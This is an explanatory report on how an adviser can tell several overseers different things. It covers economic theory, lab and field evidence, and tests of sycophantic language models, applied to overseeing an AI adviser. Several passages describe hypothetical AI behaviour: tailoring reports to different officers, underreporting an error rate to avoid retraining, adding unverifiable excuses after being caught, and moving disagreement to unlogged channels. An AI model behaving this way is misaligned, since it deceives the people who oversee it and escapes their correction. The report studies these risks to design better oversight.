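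Both school procedures assign places using students' ranked choices and their priority at each school. Under *immediate acceptance*, each round's admissions are final. If the authority breaks the rules, some student will have missed a place that went to another with a weaker claim, and the two can discover this by comparing their applications. Under *deferred acceptance*, admissions stay provisional until the end, and a student admitted in one round can lose the place to someone another school rejects in a later round. One student's result can therefore depend on any other student's application.

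Under deferred acceptance, the index remains *N* even if the authority publishes every student's choices, every placement and the lowest priority score that each school admitted. This is because a change in one of the scores that are still private could account for the result. But deferred acceptance also lets students safely list their true preferences, so here too a rule that makes honesty easy for participants makes the organiser harder to check.

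The index covers mistakes as well as fraud, and Grigoryan and Möller give examples of both. Chicago's school inspectorate audited more than 18,200 elementary admissions for 2016–2017, and nearly 6,900 failed. Some principals didn't know the rules, while others favoured particular children. In Boston in 2020, an error kept many students from applying to the city's selective schools. A student's tutor discovered the error, not the internal audit.

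An outside auditor faces the same problem if it sees only some of the records. With an index of 2, it detects a deviation if its sample includes the right pair of people. If it sees a share *p* of the records, the chance of that is about *p*², or 9% for a sample of 30%. With an index of *N*, an auditor missing even one record cannot detect the worst deviations. Everyone in the group has to reveal their own report to prove that something went wrong, so a higher index also means that more people must give up their privacy.

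In the engineering example, no such number exists if the adviser tells everyone the same falsehood, because the officers, unlike bidders, have no information of their own to pool.

### Proving who told two stories

Overseers who compare messages also have to trust each other. If the budget officer has a message from the adviser reading "unsafe", but the safety officer says the adviser reported "safe", either the adviser or the safety officer could be lying. Computer scientists call this the *Byzantine generals problem*, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described in 1982. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and some of these people, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all settle on the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal.

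When a commander sends orders to two lieutenants and one of the three may be a traitor, no procedure using unsigned messages can guarantee that loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that they obey the commander if the commander is loyal. A lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander and "the commander told me to retreat" from the other lieutenant cannot tell which of those two is the traitor.

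Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three reports he has, counting the commander's own message. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant gets the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, so a false report can't change the majority. In general, a group that may contain *f* traitors needs at least 3*f* + 1 members, including the commander.

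Letting the parties talk to each other can reduce how many are needed to keep a reliable record. *Auditing without Leaks Despite Curiosity* (2025) reports a result by Del Pozzo, Milani and Rapetti about servers that store data and record who has read it. If *f* of the servers may behave arbitrarily, a reliable record requires at least 4*f* + 1 servers when they cannot communicate, but only 3*f* + 1 when they can.

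If the adviser signs every message with a digital signature that nobody else can forge, an officer can no longer misquote it, and two officers are enough. Two signed messages that contradict each other prove that the adviser gave conflicting accounts, as long as both have a date and a clear subject. Otherwise the adviser could say that the project changed between the two reports, or that they were about different things.

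Signatures help only if someone compares the two messages, and public logs make this easier. Web browsers, for example, rely on certificates to check that they have reached the right site. A certificate issuer that is dishonest or has been hacked could create a false certificate and show it to a single victim. Under Certificate Transparency, a widely used system, issuers enter their certificates in public logs, which website owners can search for certificates they never requested.

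The operator of a log could also show the victim a version that contains the false certificate and the website's owner a version that does not. To guard against this, the operator regularly signs a short *fingerprint* of the whole log, computed so that changing any entry would change it. Readers can compare fingerprints instead of the full contents. Two different signed fingerprints for a log of the same length prove that the operator kept two versions. Readers can also check that a newer version only adds entries to an older one. These checks expose the deception only if a reader of one version comes into contact with a reader of the other.

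An organisation could keep an AI adviser's reports in such a log so that each officer could confirm the other had access to the same text.

### When sharing weakens oversight

Sharing information can also lead overseers to do less. *Information Sharing in Common Agency* (Maier and Ottaviani, 2008) studies two principals who both benefit from one agent's work, such as two bodies that fund the same research. Neither can see how hard the agent works, so each pays the agent according to its own imprecise measure of effort.

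If the two funders share their measures, both can judge the agent's effort more accurately, but each also has a reason to rely on the other's payments. In Maier and Ottaviani's model, a funder who shares measures pays less per unit of measured effort when the other pays more, whereas with private measures the rate one funder pays doesn't depend on the other's.

Maier and Ottaviani's numerical illustration shows how this can reduce effort. The first funder's measure has an error variance of 1 and the second's has 0.16. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to the two of them together, and the agent's aversion to risk and cost of effort are both set at 1. Suppose that the first funder receives 15% of the benefit. The model's formulas then give these results:

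| | Private measures | Shared measures |
|---|---|---|
| First funder's rate | 0.075 | 0.042 |
| Second funder's rate | 0.733 | 0.742 |
| Agent's effort | 0.808 | 0.784 |
| Total welfare | 0.436 | 0.434 |

The first funder cuts its rate by almost half, and the second makes up little of the difference. Better measurement makes the agent's pay less risky, but this gain is too small to offset the agent's lower effort.

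The loss here is about 0.3%. With these variances, sharing does harm only if the less informed funder receives between about 6% and 22% of the benefit, and the loss never exceeds about 0.4%. Below 6%, the less informed funder offers the agent so little that its information is more useful if the other funder has it. If the two funders benefit equally, sharing raises total welfare by about 8%. Maier and Ottaviani describe the harmful range as relatively small. They also find that funders who decide separately whether to share will reach the better of the two outcomes, provided each receives a fixed fraction of the total.

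In *Information alliance in common agency*, Costa Lima, Moreira and colleagues (2026) find a stronger case for sharing information when one agent works on two independent projects with different owners. In their model, an owner gains by giving information to the other owner, not by receiving it.

Suppose an agent works on two projects, each for a different owner. Working on a project costs the agent 1 and raises its chance of success from 40% to 80%, and the owners can pay bonuses but cannot impose fines. If neither owner shares information, each has to pay a bonus of 2.5 for success, which costs 2 on average. If the first owner tells the second whether the first project succeeded, the second can instead pay a bonus of 3.125 only when both projects succeed. This also costs 2 on average, because both succeed 64% of the time. But it gives the agent another reason to work on the first project,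 so the first owner can halve its own bonus to 1.25.

The owners gain at the agent's expense. Costa Lima and colleagues show that sharing can give the owners the same payoffs as a full merger, and suggest that competition authorities should watch for firms that use it to avoid merger rules. Their result also requires the second owner to rewrite its bonus in a way that helps the first, although the second owner gains nothing directly.

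Both models are about effort, not honesty, and in both the principals get their information without spending time or money. Overseers who check an adviser's claims usually have to spend one or the other. If the safety officer knows that the budget officer will share the results of a site inspection, the safety officer may not carry out another. Both officers would then have the same results, whereas without sharing they might have had two inspections to compare.

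## Laboratory experiments with human senders and receivers

The theory assumes that people work out how a second audience changes an adviser's incentives. Battaglini and Makarov tested this assumption in what they describe as the first experiment with one adviser and several overseers. They recruited 48 Princeton students and paid them according to the points they earned.

In each round, the adviser saw the result of a coin toss and sent the message "Heads" or "Tails". An overseer who had not seen the coin then chose between two actions, one that paid off after heads and one after tails. The students first played 18 rounds in pairs, then 20 rounds in groups of three, in which the adviser sent one public message to two overseers. Partners and roles changed at random every round.

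Battaglini and Makarov built each three-person game from two of the pair games, which let them create all five of Farrell and Gibbons's cases. Under one-sided discipline, for example, the adviser gained 25 points if the first overseer chose correctly and 15 if the second chose wrongly. For subversion, they cut the 25 points to 10. Under mutual discipline, the adviser always wanted the first overseer to bet on tails and the second to bet on heads, but gained 20 points from whichever of those bets was right and 10 from the other.

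The table shows how often advisers told the truth and how often overseers followed the public message, that is, took the action that would be right if the message were true. An uninformative message is true half the time.

| Case | True, first overseer alone | True, second overseer alone | True in public (predicted) | First overseer followed | Second overseer followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97% | 96% | 100% (100%) | 98% | 97% |
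| One-sided discipline | 96% | 72% | 92% (100%) | 97% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% | 63% | 94% (100%) | 95% | 92% |
| Subversion | 97% | 72% | 80% (50%) | 22% | 69% |
| No communication | 72% | 63% | 56% (50%) | 55% | 70% |

### Advisers adjusted better than overseers

Comparing each public game with its two pair games gives ten tests, and the advisers' behaviour fitted the theory in all ten. Mutual discipline had the largest effect, raising truth-telling from 43% and 63% in the pair games to 94% in public. Subversion reduced it from 97% to 80%, but the theory predicted a larger drop, to 50%.

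However, the theory predicted a change in only four of the ten tests, and a prediction of no change is easy to confirm with only 64 to 72 messages per game. In one of the other six, truth-telling fell from 72% to 56%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The four predicted changes in the advisers' behaviour were all significant, but the tests treat every message as independent even though the same 48 people sent them all.

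The overseers' behaviour fitted the theory in eight of the ten tests, but in only two of the four where the theory predicted a change. In one failure, the second overseer under mutual discipline followed the message slightly more often than in private, but not significantly. The other failure, under one-sided discipline, was much larger. The second overseer should have trusted the public message, because the adviser cared more about informing the first. Advisers told the truth 92% of the time, but the second overseer followed only 17% of their messages.

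Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these overseers considered their own conflict with the adviser and ignored the other overseer. This can't be the whole explanation, because students with the same conflict followed 56% of messages when they were the only overseer. When the message was public, most did the opposite of what it implied, as if it were almost certainly a lie.

If overseers were as likely to follow a false message as a true one, these rates imply that the second overseer chose correctly about 52% of the time alone and 22% in public. The overseer would have chosen correctly 50% of the time by tossing a coin and 92% by believing every message.

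Distrust also caused much of the harm under subversion. By the same calculation, the first overseer's share of correct choices fell from about 95% to 33%, but it would have fallen only to 80% if the overseer had kept believing the adviser.

Under mutual discipline, making the message public raised the first overseer's correct choices from about 46% to 90%, and the second's from about 59% to 87%. Publicity gave the adviser a reason to be honest, but the overseers may not have understood that this made the message more reliable, since they had already followed 81% and 85% of the private messages.

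A public message helps an overseer who starts out suspicious only if the overseer recognises that the other reader has changed the adviser's incentives. The students often missed this even though they could see the adviser's payoffs, so telling a safety officer who else reads a report may not be enough for the officer to recognise it.

Overseers improved with practice. Battaglini and Makarov's regressions compare games in which an overseer's own relationship with the adviser pointed to the wrong answer with games in which it did not. For the second overseer, the gap in mistakes between these games shrank from about 59 percentage points in the first public round to about 23 in the twentieth. Twenty rounds is a lot for an organisation to rely on, particularly if overseers rarely learn whether a report was true.

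Overseers may also believe a message and still use it badly. In *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, Li and Peeters gave an established firm a reason to understate demand to two potential competitors. The firm's messages were more truthful than theory predicts, and the competitors learned from them. But the competitors' decisions about entering the market were no more efficient than they could have been without communication. Li and Peeters suggest that the competitors may have been too cautious.

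### More honesty and more trust than theory predicts

Many advisers told the truth when lying would have earned them more. About 10% of the students in the pair games and 38% in the public games were truthful at least 80% of the time, even when their interests conflicted with the overseer's. This helps to explain why subversion reduced honesty so little. In the 2014 version of their paper, Battaglini and Makarov report that some people were systematically truthful as advisers and trusting as overseers.

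Overseers were most credulous when their interests conflicted only partly with the adviser's. If the adviser wanted them to be wrong after both heads and tails, they followed 56% or 57% of its private messages. If the adviser always wanted the same action, so that their interests conflicted after only one result of the coin toss, they followed 81% or 85%. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that partial conflict is harder to notice. The adviser has this kind of conflict with each officer in the engineering example.

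An AI adviser might be more or less honest than these students when it would benefit from lying. The finding on whether publicity raises or lowers honesty may therefore carry over to AI systems better than the percentages do.

### What the one-overseer games leave out

The students in Battaglini and Makarov's experiment always played the pair games first, so practice could explain some of the differences between private and public messages. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the main pattern, though, because the same students told the truth 94% of the time in one public game and 56% of the time in another.

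A more important limitation is that no adviser chose between different private messages to two people. The experiment shows what happens when a second overseer joins a conversation, not how often people tailor their messages when they can.

Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences: An Experiment*, included private messages to two overseers and used five states instead of two. They found that public messages disciplined advisers, but much less than theory predicts. They analysed the results with a *level-k* model, which classifies people by how many steps ahead they reason about what others will do. People reasoned fewer steps ahead in public. They reasoned further ahead when writing privately to two overseers than to one, so an adviser's behaviour with a single overseer may poorly predict its behaviour with two private channels.

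### When the same lie suits both listeners

Battaglini and Makarov's games never gave the adviser a single lie that would suit both overseers, as with the safety officer and the site director. In the "no communication" game, the adviser wanted both overseers to be wrong however the coin landed.

*The Role of Verifiability and Privacy in the Strategic Provision of Performance Feedback* (Ertac, Koçkesen and Ozdemir, 2016) reports an experiment with 132 participants at two Turkish universities. A supervisor acted as the adviser, and two workers were the listeners. The workers spent two minutes on sums or verbal questions, and only the supervisor learned whether each had reached a target score. The supervisor then gave feedback, and the workers estimated their chances of success in a second round.

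Workers with little confidence could end up in a lottery instead of doing the second task. The supervisor earned a bonus only if both workers did the task, so the supervisor wanted both to think they had succeeded in the first round. In some rounds the supervisor could lie, and in others could only report the truth or say nothing. The table shows how often supervisors gave each kind of feedback.

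| Supervisor's feedback | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Lying possible: "success" after a success | 94% | 85% |
| Lying possible: "success" after a failure | 54% | 38% |
| Lying impossible: disclosed a success | 97% | 82% |
| Lying impossible: disclosed a failure | 44% | 57% |

Supervisors lied less often in public, but they also reported fewer genuine successes. If half of the workers succeeded, a report of success would be true about 64% of the time in private and 69% in public. The difference in lying is uncertain because the experiment had only 44 supervisors, and each gave feedback to two workers once in private and once in public.

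When lying was possible, the workers' beliefs did not move measurably towards the truth, whether the feedback was private or public. This is consistent with the theory, which suggests that making feedback public does little to help its recipients when the adviser has one convenient lie.

When supervisors could not lie, their feedback did move workers' beliefs towards the truth, and private feedback came closest to the effect of accurate reports from a computer. When feedback was public, the supervisor had to disclose both results or neither, so hiding one worker's failure meant also hiding the other's success.

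Even then, the workers learned less than they could have. Supervisors privately disclosed 97% of successes and 44% of failures, so if half of the workers succeeded, about 95% of those who heard nothing would have failed. Yet these workers did not become measurably less confident. An organisation that relies on overseers to treat missing proof as bad news might do better to tell them to do so.

The public feedback also let each worker see what the supervisor had told the other. Praise raised a worker's confidence less when the other worker was praised too, even though the two results were independent. This is reasonable when the supervisor can lie, because a supervisor who praises both workers may be flattering them, while one who reports a failure is probably being honest. But the effect also appeared, in a weaker form, when the supervisor couldn't lie, which suggests that some workers were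 just comparing themselves with each other.

### How people used separate private channels

When people can tell two listeners different things in private, they often do. Grandjean, Mantovani and colleagues (2014), in *Whom are you talking with?*, had 210 people in Berlin play a game in groups of three. Each player chose X or Y, with these payoffs:

| Choices | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All three choose X | €8 each |
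| Two choose X, one chooses Y | Nothing for anyone |
| One chooses X, two choose Y | €16 for each player who chose Y, nothing for the third |
| All three choose Y | €4 each |

Before choosing, players in most groups could tell each other what they intended to do, so each was both a sender and a receiver. All three players in a group could gain by agreeing on X, but any two could gain more by secretly agreeing on Y while the third still expected X.

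Players chose X 65% of the time with public messages and 21% of the time with private messages, about the same as with no messages (22%). On average, 47% of players ended the private discussion by announcing X to one partner and Y to the other, so at least one announcement was false. This share rose from 26% in the first round to 54% in the eighth and last. Among players who had seen only announcements of X, about 80% chose X in the early rounds, and more than a third still did so in the final rounds.

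Grandjean and colleagues also let some groups send both public and private messages. Players in these groups publicly announced X 84% of the time, almost as often as in groups with only public messages (86%). But they chose X only 15% of the time, and 54% of players announced X publicly while privately telling one partner X and the other Y.

Goltsman and Pavlov's scheme, in which an adviser makes a public statement and then gives details privately, depends on the adviser sometimes withholding those details. Grandjean and colleagues' players were not required to withhold anything. An organisation that introduces public reports but leaves every private channel open may therefore get reports that look the same but are much less informative.

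Neither Ertac and colleagues nor Grandjean and colleagues let receivers compare their private messages before acting. In the Berlin groups with only private messages, comparing messages would have exposed a contradiction in nearly half of the cases, at least until players began to expect comparisons.

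## Evidence from finance, central banking and taxation

Firms and officials usually have more at stake than people in a laboratory, and governments have sometimes changed the rules about who hears what firms and officials say. Four such changes affected US companies, US central bankers and firms in Ecuador. Their effects are harder to interpret than the results of a coin-toss experiment, because researchers seldom know the true state of affairs and other things changed at the same time.

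### A ban on telling favoured analysts first

Before October 2000, a US company could give important news to a few stock analysts or large investors before anyone else. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this with Regulation Fair Disclosure. A company that privately discloses *material* information, which is information important enough to affect an investor's decision, must now promptly publish it. But a company can also comply by telling nobody, because the rule doesn't require it to disclose the information in the first place.

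In *Regulation FD*, a review of the academic research, Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013) find that some firms expanded their public disclosures, and that investors in the average firm do not seem to have become less informed. But the total amount of information in the market fell for small or high-technology firms, which Koch and colleagues call a chilling effect.

Subversion could explain this effect. A young technology company might describe its plans to an analyst in private but not in a public statement that its competitors will read. The analyst then loses the information without anyone else gaining it. A large company with less to fear from competitors would be more willing to publish. This is only a guess, since small companies may instead have found it too expensive to communicate with the whole market. Companies can also get into legal trouble for lying to investors, so the rule's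 effects are better evidence about withholding the truth than about cheap talk.

The main reason to doubt that the rule left investors less informed about high-technology firms is its timing. It took effect for US companies all at once, a few months after technology shares began to collapse, so investors might have become less informed anyway.

A later court case allows a better comparison, because enforcement changed while the rule stayed the same. In 2005 the SEC lost its first case under the rule, against the software company Siebel Systems. Ali, Durney and colleagues (2025), in *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts*, find that analysts' reports became more informative after the decision, especially when outsiders could observe that a private meeting had taken place. The effect faded once the SEC resumed enforcement in 2009. Ali and colleagues could not listen to the conversations,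 but they infer that managers told analysts more in private when they had less to fear from the SEC. The financial crisis fell within the same period, but it would not easily explain why the effect was strongest around private meetings.

Private meetings remain legal if executives disclose nothing material. Koch and colleagues note that an analyst can still combine immaterial details into a valuable picture. Official guidance encourages companies to give all investors equal access to such meetings and to consider beforehand what is material. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Reg FD's Dilemma* (2024), which introduces a study that invited 273 investor relations officers to take part, points out that equal access to meetings is not enough if executives say more to some investors during them. IR Magazine's *It's not what you said, it's the way that you said it*, apparently reporting on the same study, suggests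 that careful preparation may even help companies favour the investors they prefer.

An organisation could impose a similar rule on an AI adviser, requiring that anything important it tells one officer go to all of them. The organisation could enforce this more easily than the SEC can enforce its rule, because it could record every private session. But the adviser could still comply by telling nobody, or by giving one officer many details that were unimportant individually but revealing together. The organisation would therefore also need to require the adviser to report important information, and have someone read whole conversations instead of checking each message separately.

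### Central bankers who learned that the public would read their words

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are seven governors based in Washington and 12 presidents of regional banks. Only 12 of the 19 vote at any one time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same for new ones.

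Researchers can compare what members of the Federal Open Market Committee said when they expected only colleagues to hear with what they said when they expected the public to read it. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Each member is an adviser here, with colleagues as one audience and the public as another. Members often gave the two audiences different impressions. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, examined the meetings from 1989 to 1997. According to her corrected figures, voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's interest rate proposal 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Members without a vote, who had no public position to keep consistent with their words, voiced disagreement 19.3% of the time. (Meade originally reported 28% for voters and 34% for non-voters,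 but her main conclusions did not change.)

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses 72 meetings from the same years to compare members' behaviour before and after the discovery. Meade and Stasavage found that members became less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud, even after adjusting for economic conditions and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. Members' votes, which had always been public, did not change. Members also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it.

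Members' statements therefore matched their votes more closely after 1993, but only because members had changed what they said. A count of contradictions would have shown an improvement, even though members were hearing fewer objections from their colleagues.

### Better preparation and more conformity

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found that publication also had a benefit. They studied the 19 members in office at the time of the discovery, using 920 observations from 1989 to 1997, each covering one member at one meeting. They analysed the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, separately from the discussion of policy, which is more spontaneous and begins with the chairman's proposal.

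Differences between the years before and after 1993 could reflect changes in the economy as well as the effect of publication. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with experienced members at the same meetings. Newcomers have less of a reputation to rely on, so they should care more about how they look in a transcript. The table shows the change for the average member and the additional change for a newcomer relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. Percentages are relative to the average before publication.

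| | Economy: average member | Economy: newcomers' additional change | Policy: average member | Policy: newcomers' additional change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% (weak evidence) | No clear change | +30% | No clear change |
| Separate statements | No clear change | No clear change | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | No clear change | No clear change | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +53% | +48% | +45% | +78% |

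Members seem to have arrived with more data and longer prepared speeches, and asked each other fewer questions. Hansen and colleagues also used a computer model to sort the members' words into 40 topics. Relative to experienced members, newcomers covered a wider range of topics after 1993 when discussing the economy and a narrower range when discussing policy. In policy discussions, their estimated chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan also rose by 3.5%.

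Hansen and colleagues call the additional preparation "discipline", a word Farrell and Gibbons use differently. To compare the gain from preparation with the loss from conformity, they measured how well a member's topics predicted what others talked about later. By this measure, newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the method. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain was larger, but a member can influence what others talk about without being right.

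Some of the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. After 1993 the staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short remarks and lowered the count of statements. The comparison with experienced members should largely correct for this, because the editing affected everyone. Hansen and colleagues repeated this comparison using October 1990 as a false date for the change. Newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy rose about as much after the false date as after the real one, although the increase was not statistically significant. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's measure of disagreement, newcomers did not change significantly more than experienced members.

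### Did publication improve the advice?

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, studied whether publication improved members' advice. They fitted a model to the committee's deliberations from 1970 to 2008 and calculated how often each member recommended the right policy, which in the model is looser money in a recession and tighter money in a boom. They estimated that publication improved recommendations in recessions and worsened them in booms, but improved them overall.

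The main reason was that members suppressed their policy biases to look competent and impartial. Conformity rose among governors and fell among regional presidents. These results depend on the model, because nobody can directly observe which recommendation was right. The model assumes that each member is either an expert who always knows the state of the economy or someone less well informed who wants to look like an expert. It leaves out the extra preparation that Hansen and colleagues found.

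The committee therefore seems to combine features of two of Farrell and Gibbons's cases. Publication seems to have made members less candid with their colleagues, as in subversion, but it also restrained their biases, as in one-sided discipline.

Some of the debate may also have moved outside the meeting. Calomiris (2020) writes that members negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements there. His figures imply that governors cast 204 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993 but only four from 1994 to 2013, while regional presidents cast 72 in the later period. Governors work in the same buildings as the chairman, so they can easily settle differences in advance. Publishing the transcripts can't fully explain the fall in governors' dissents, since votes were already public and Meade and Stasavage found no effect on them up to 1997. Private negotiation probably doesn't explain the findings of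 Hansen and colleagues, because their main results became stronger when they left out the governors other than Greenspan.

An AI adviser has no career to protect, but its training may reward it for messages that readers approve of. If those readers could also see its discussions with other AI systems, the discussions might become tidier and contain less disagreement. The benefit of extra preparation may not carry over to AI systems, because it came from people spending more time on their work. And if an organisation published only some of its AI systems' channels, the systems could move their disagreements to the unpublished ones, as the governors may have done.

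### One profit figure for investors and the tax authority

US companies calculate their profits twice, once for investors and once for the tax authority. They have reasons to make the first figure high and the second low. Hanlon and Shevlin (2005), in *Book-Tax Conformity for Corporate Income*, report that the profits companies showed investors increasingly exceeded their taxable profits in the late 1990s. Many people suspected that companies were inflating the profits they showed investors, sheltering income from tax, or both.

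One proposed remedy is *book-tax conformity*, bringing the two calculations closer together or requiring a single one. Its supporters expect the two temptations to restrain each other, much as in mutual discipline, because a company that exaggerated its profits would pay tax on the exaggeration and one that hid them would disappoint its investors.

But a tax return is not cheap talk by Farrell and Gibbons's definition, because the tax bill depends on the report itself. Suppose that reporting an extra $1 million in profit costs a company $250,000 in tax but brings it $200,000 in benefits from investors' response. With separate reports, the company overstates its profit to investors and understates it to the tax authority. With a single report, it understates its profit to both, because the tax saving is worth more. Investors could correct for this if every company understated by the same amount,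 but some companies have more room to shift income than others, and investors cannot see how much each one shifts.

Hanlon, Maydew and Shevlin (2008), in *An unintended consequence of book-tax conformity*, tested this with companies that had calculated taxable income on a *cash* basis, counting money when it came in or went out. A rule change forced them to use the *accrual* method, which counts income when a company earns it, as accounts for investors do. After the change, these companies' reported profits became less informative to investors, compared with those of companies the change did not affect.

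This is useful evidence about audiences because the rule changed the accounting method for the tax return but not for the investors' report. The likely explanation is that the companies had a new reason to adjust their accrual figures, which now affected their tax bills. The main doubt is whether the two groups were comparable, since companies that used the cash method may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their profits or their investors.

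Hanlon, Laplante and Shevlin (2005), in *Evidence for the Possible Information Loss of Conforming Book Income*, estimated that investors would lose about 50% of the information if taxable income replaced the profit measure reported to them. The estimate assumes that companies would go on reporting as before, so it does not account for how they would react to the change.

Later research generally finds that closer book-tax conformity leads companies to defer more income and tell investors less. For example, *Book-tax conformity, earnings persistence* (Atwood, Drake and Myers, 2010) examines how conformity affects the link between a company's current profits and its future cash flows.

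The same problem could arise with an AI adviser if one reader responded automatically to what the adviser reported. Suppose a developer retrains an AI system whenever it reports an error rate above 5%, and users read the same report to decide how much to trust the system. If the system had learned to avoid retraining, it would have a reason to report 4.9% to everyone. Two reports that both audiences could read might then be more useful than one, because a gap between them would be informative. At the very least, the developer could base its retraining decision on a measurement the system does not supply.

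### Firms that corrected one line and changed another

The other three rules changed who could see a report or what depended on it. Ecuador's tax authority instead checked firms' reports against third-party records. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied what happened when the authority told firms about the discrepancies it found.

The tax authority could estimate a firm's revenue from its customers' purchase records, credit card sales, customs data and bank records. These sources missed some sales, particularly cash sales to consumers, so the estimate was usually a minimum. Among firms for which such records existed, 24% of tax returns for 2009 and 2010 reported less revenue than the estimate.

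In 2011 and 2012 the authority sent almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct old tax returns. In notices about 2008 returns, it told firms only that they had reported too little revenue. In those about 2009 and 2010, it also gave its own figure.

| | No figure given (2008) | Figure given (2009) | Figure given (2010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices sent | 3,136 | 2,221 | 2,636 |
| Firms that filed a new return | 19% | 11% | 16% |
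| New returns that matched the authority's figure exactly | 6% | 39% | 35% |

Among firms that raised their reported revenue, those that knew the tax authority's figure raised it by an average of 93 cents per dollar of discrepancy, compared with 36 cents for those that did not. But the firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of additional revenue. Ecuador taxes profit, so the corrections made little difference to the tax they owed.

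In a sample notice, the firm had declared $190,500 in revenue and the authority had found $255,300, a gap of $64,800. With the average response, the firm would add about $60,300 in revenue and $57,900 in costs, so its taxable profit would rise by only $2,400. It would owe about $500 more in tax, compared with about $13,800 if it had added all the missing revenue and left its costs unchanged.

Carrillo and colleagues estimate that the notices raised about $2 million in total. The firms that filed new returns would have paid around $23 million more if they had matched the authority's revenue figures and changed nothing else.

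Carrillo and colleagues estimated the effect of the notices by comparing each firm's return before and after it received one. This is more convincing than most before-and-after comparisons because the tax years were already over, so firms could change only what they reported, not what they had done. Also, firms that received no notice rarely revised their returns, and the revisions they did make showed no similar pattern.

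It is harder to tell whether the additional costs were false, because some firms had probably left out real costs as well as revenue to look small and avoid attention. In the full sample, 26% of returns reported lower costs than other parties' records showed. A firm that added both might therefore have been correcting an omission.

Carrillo and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains everything. About 28% of the firms that received notices had originally reported no revenue, and more than half of the notices involved gaps above $50,000. If firms had forgotten some of their business, the forgotten part should have been about as profitable as the rest, but the two profit rates were unrelated. Firms also tended to add costs that were hard to verify, most often under "Other Administrative Costs". Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably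 fake, but they cannot rule out other explanations.

### Choosing what to check and what to reveal

Each of a firm's customers in Ecuador held part of the information that would expose a false report, as each bidder does in an auction. But no one had complete records of the firm's costs, so the firm could still report almost any profit it wanted.

An AI adviser could respond in the same way. Suppose it tells the safety officer there were two pressure alarms last month, and the officer finds nine in the sensor log. The adviser could correct the number to nine and add that seven were sensor faults. If nobody could check that claim, the adviser's conclusion that the project was safe would stand even though the officer had caught the wrong number. The officer would do better to ask which unchecked claims the conclusion depends on, and refuse to rely on any explanation the adviser added after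 the check.

The officer should also think carefully before revealing what the log shows. Firms that knew the authority's figure often matched it exactly, so their answers revealed little about how much more they had earned. Firms that did not know it corrected much less of the gap, which showed that many were still underreporting. By asking the adviser to recount the alarms without mentioning the number nine, the officer could test its candour as well as get a correction. (The authority did not assign the two kinds of notice at random, and they concerned different years, so other differences may account for part of the gap in responses.)

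Detecting a falsehood also achieves little if detection has no consequences. More than 80% of the firms did not file a new return, although some never received the notice. Under Ecuadorian law, the authority could prosecute a firm for ignoring a notice only if it had delivered the notice in person, which was too expensive to do for every firm. An organisation has more power over an AI adviser, since it can refuse to act on a report until the adviser resolves the discrepancy.

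Carrillo and colleagues expect that repeated checks might eventually lead firms to leave fewer records with other parties. An AI adviser that could choose its own tools might likewise come to prefer those that keep no log, so the organisation would need to control the logs itself.

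## Experiments on language models that face several audiences

Researchers can give a language model the same facts repeatedly, change who asks or who will read the answer, and compare the results. Nobody can rerun a meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee this way. Most of these experiments test whether models tailor what they tell different people, but very few test whether a shared channel would stop them.

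A model might tailor its answers because it is sycophantic, giving each user the answer that user would like, or because it is strategically deceptive, choosing misleading answers because they serve some objective. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) considers sycophancy the easier problem, because developers can measure it in a model's behaviour and adjust the training, whereas a strategically deceptive model might try to defeat such measurements.

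### Clearing both sides of a quarrel

On a Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. They then gave both versions to 11 models, in separate conversations, and asked whether the narrator was in the wrong. A model that judges the conflict consistently should clear one narrator and blame the other.

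On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. Tossing a coin for each narrator would clear both in 25% of the pairs, and eight of the 11 models did so more often. The measure counts only one kind of contradiction, so a model that blamed every narrator would get the best possible score, 0%. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests in 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models.

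When the models could answer at length, they accepted both narrators' framing of events in 76% of the pairs. GPT-5 did so in 81%, although it rarely cleared both sides. Two people who compared only its verdicts would usually find no contradiction, but if they compared its full answers, they would see that it had challenged neither person's version of the story.

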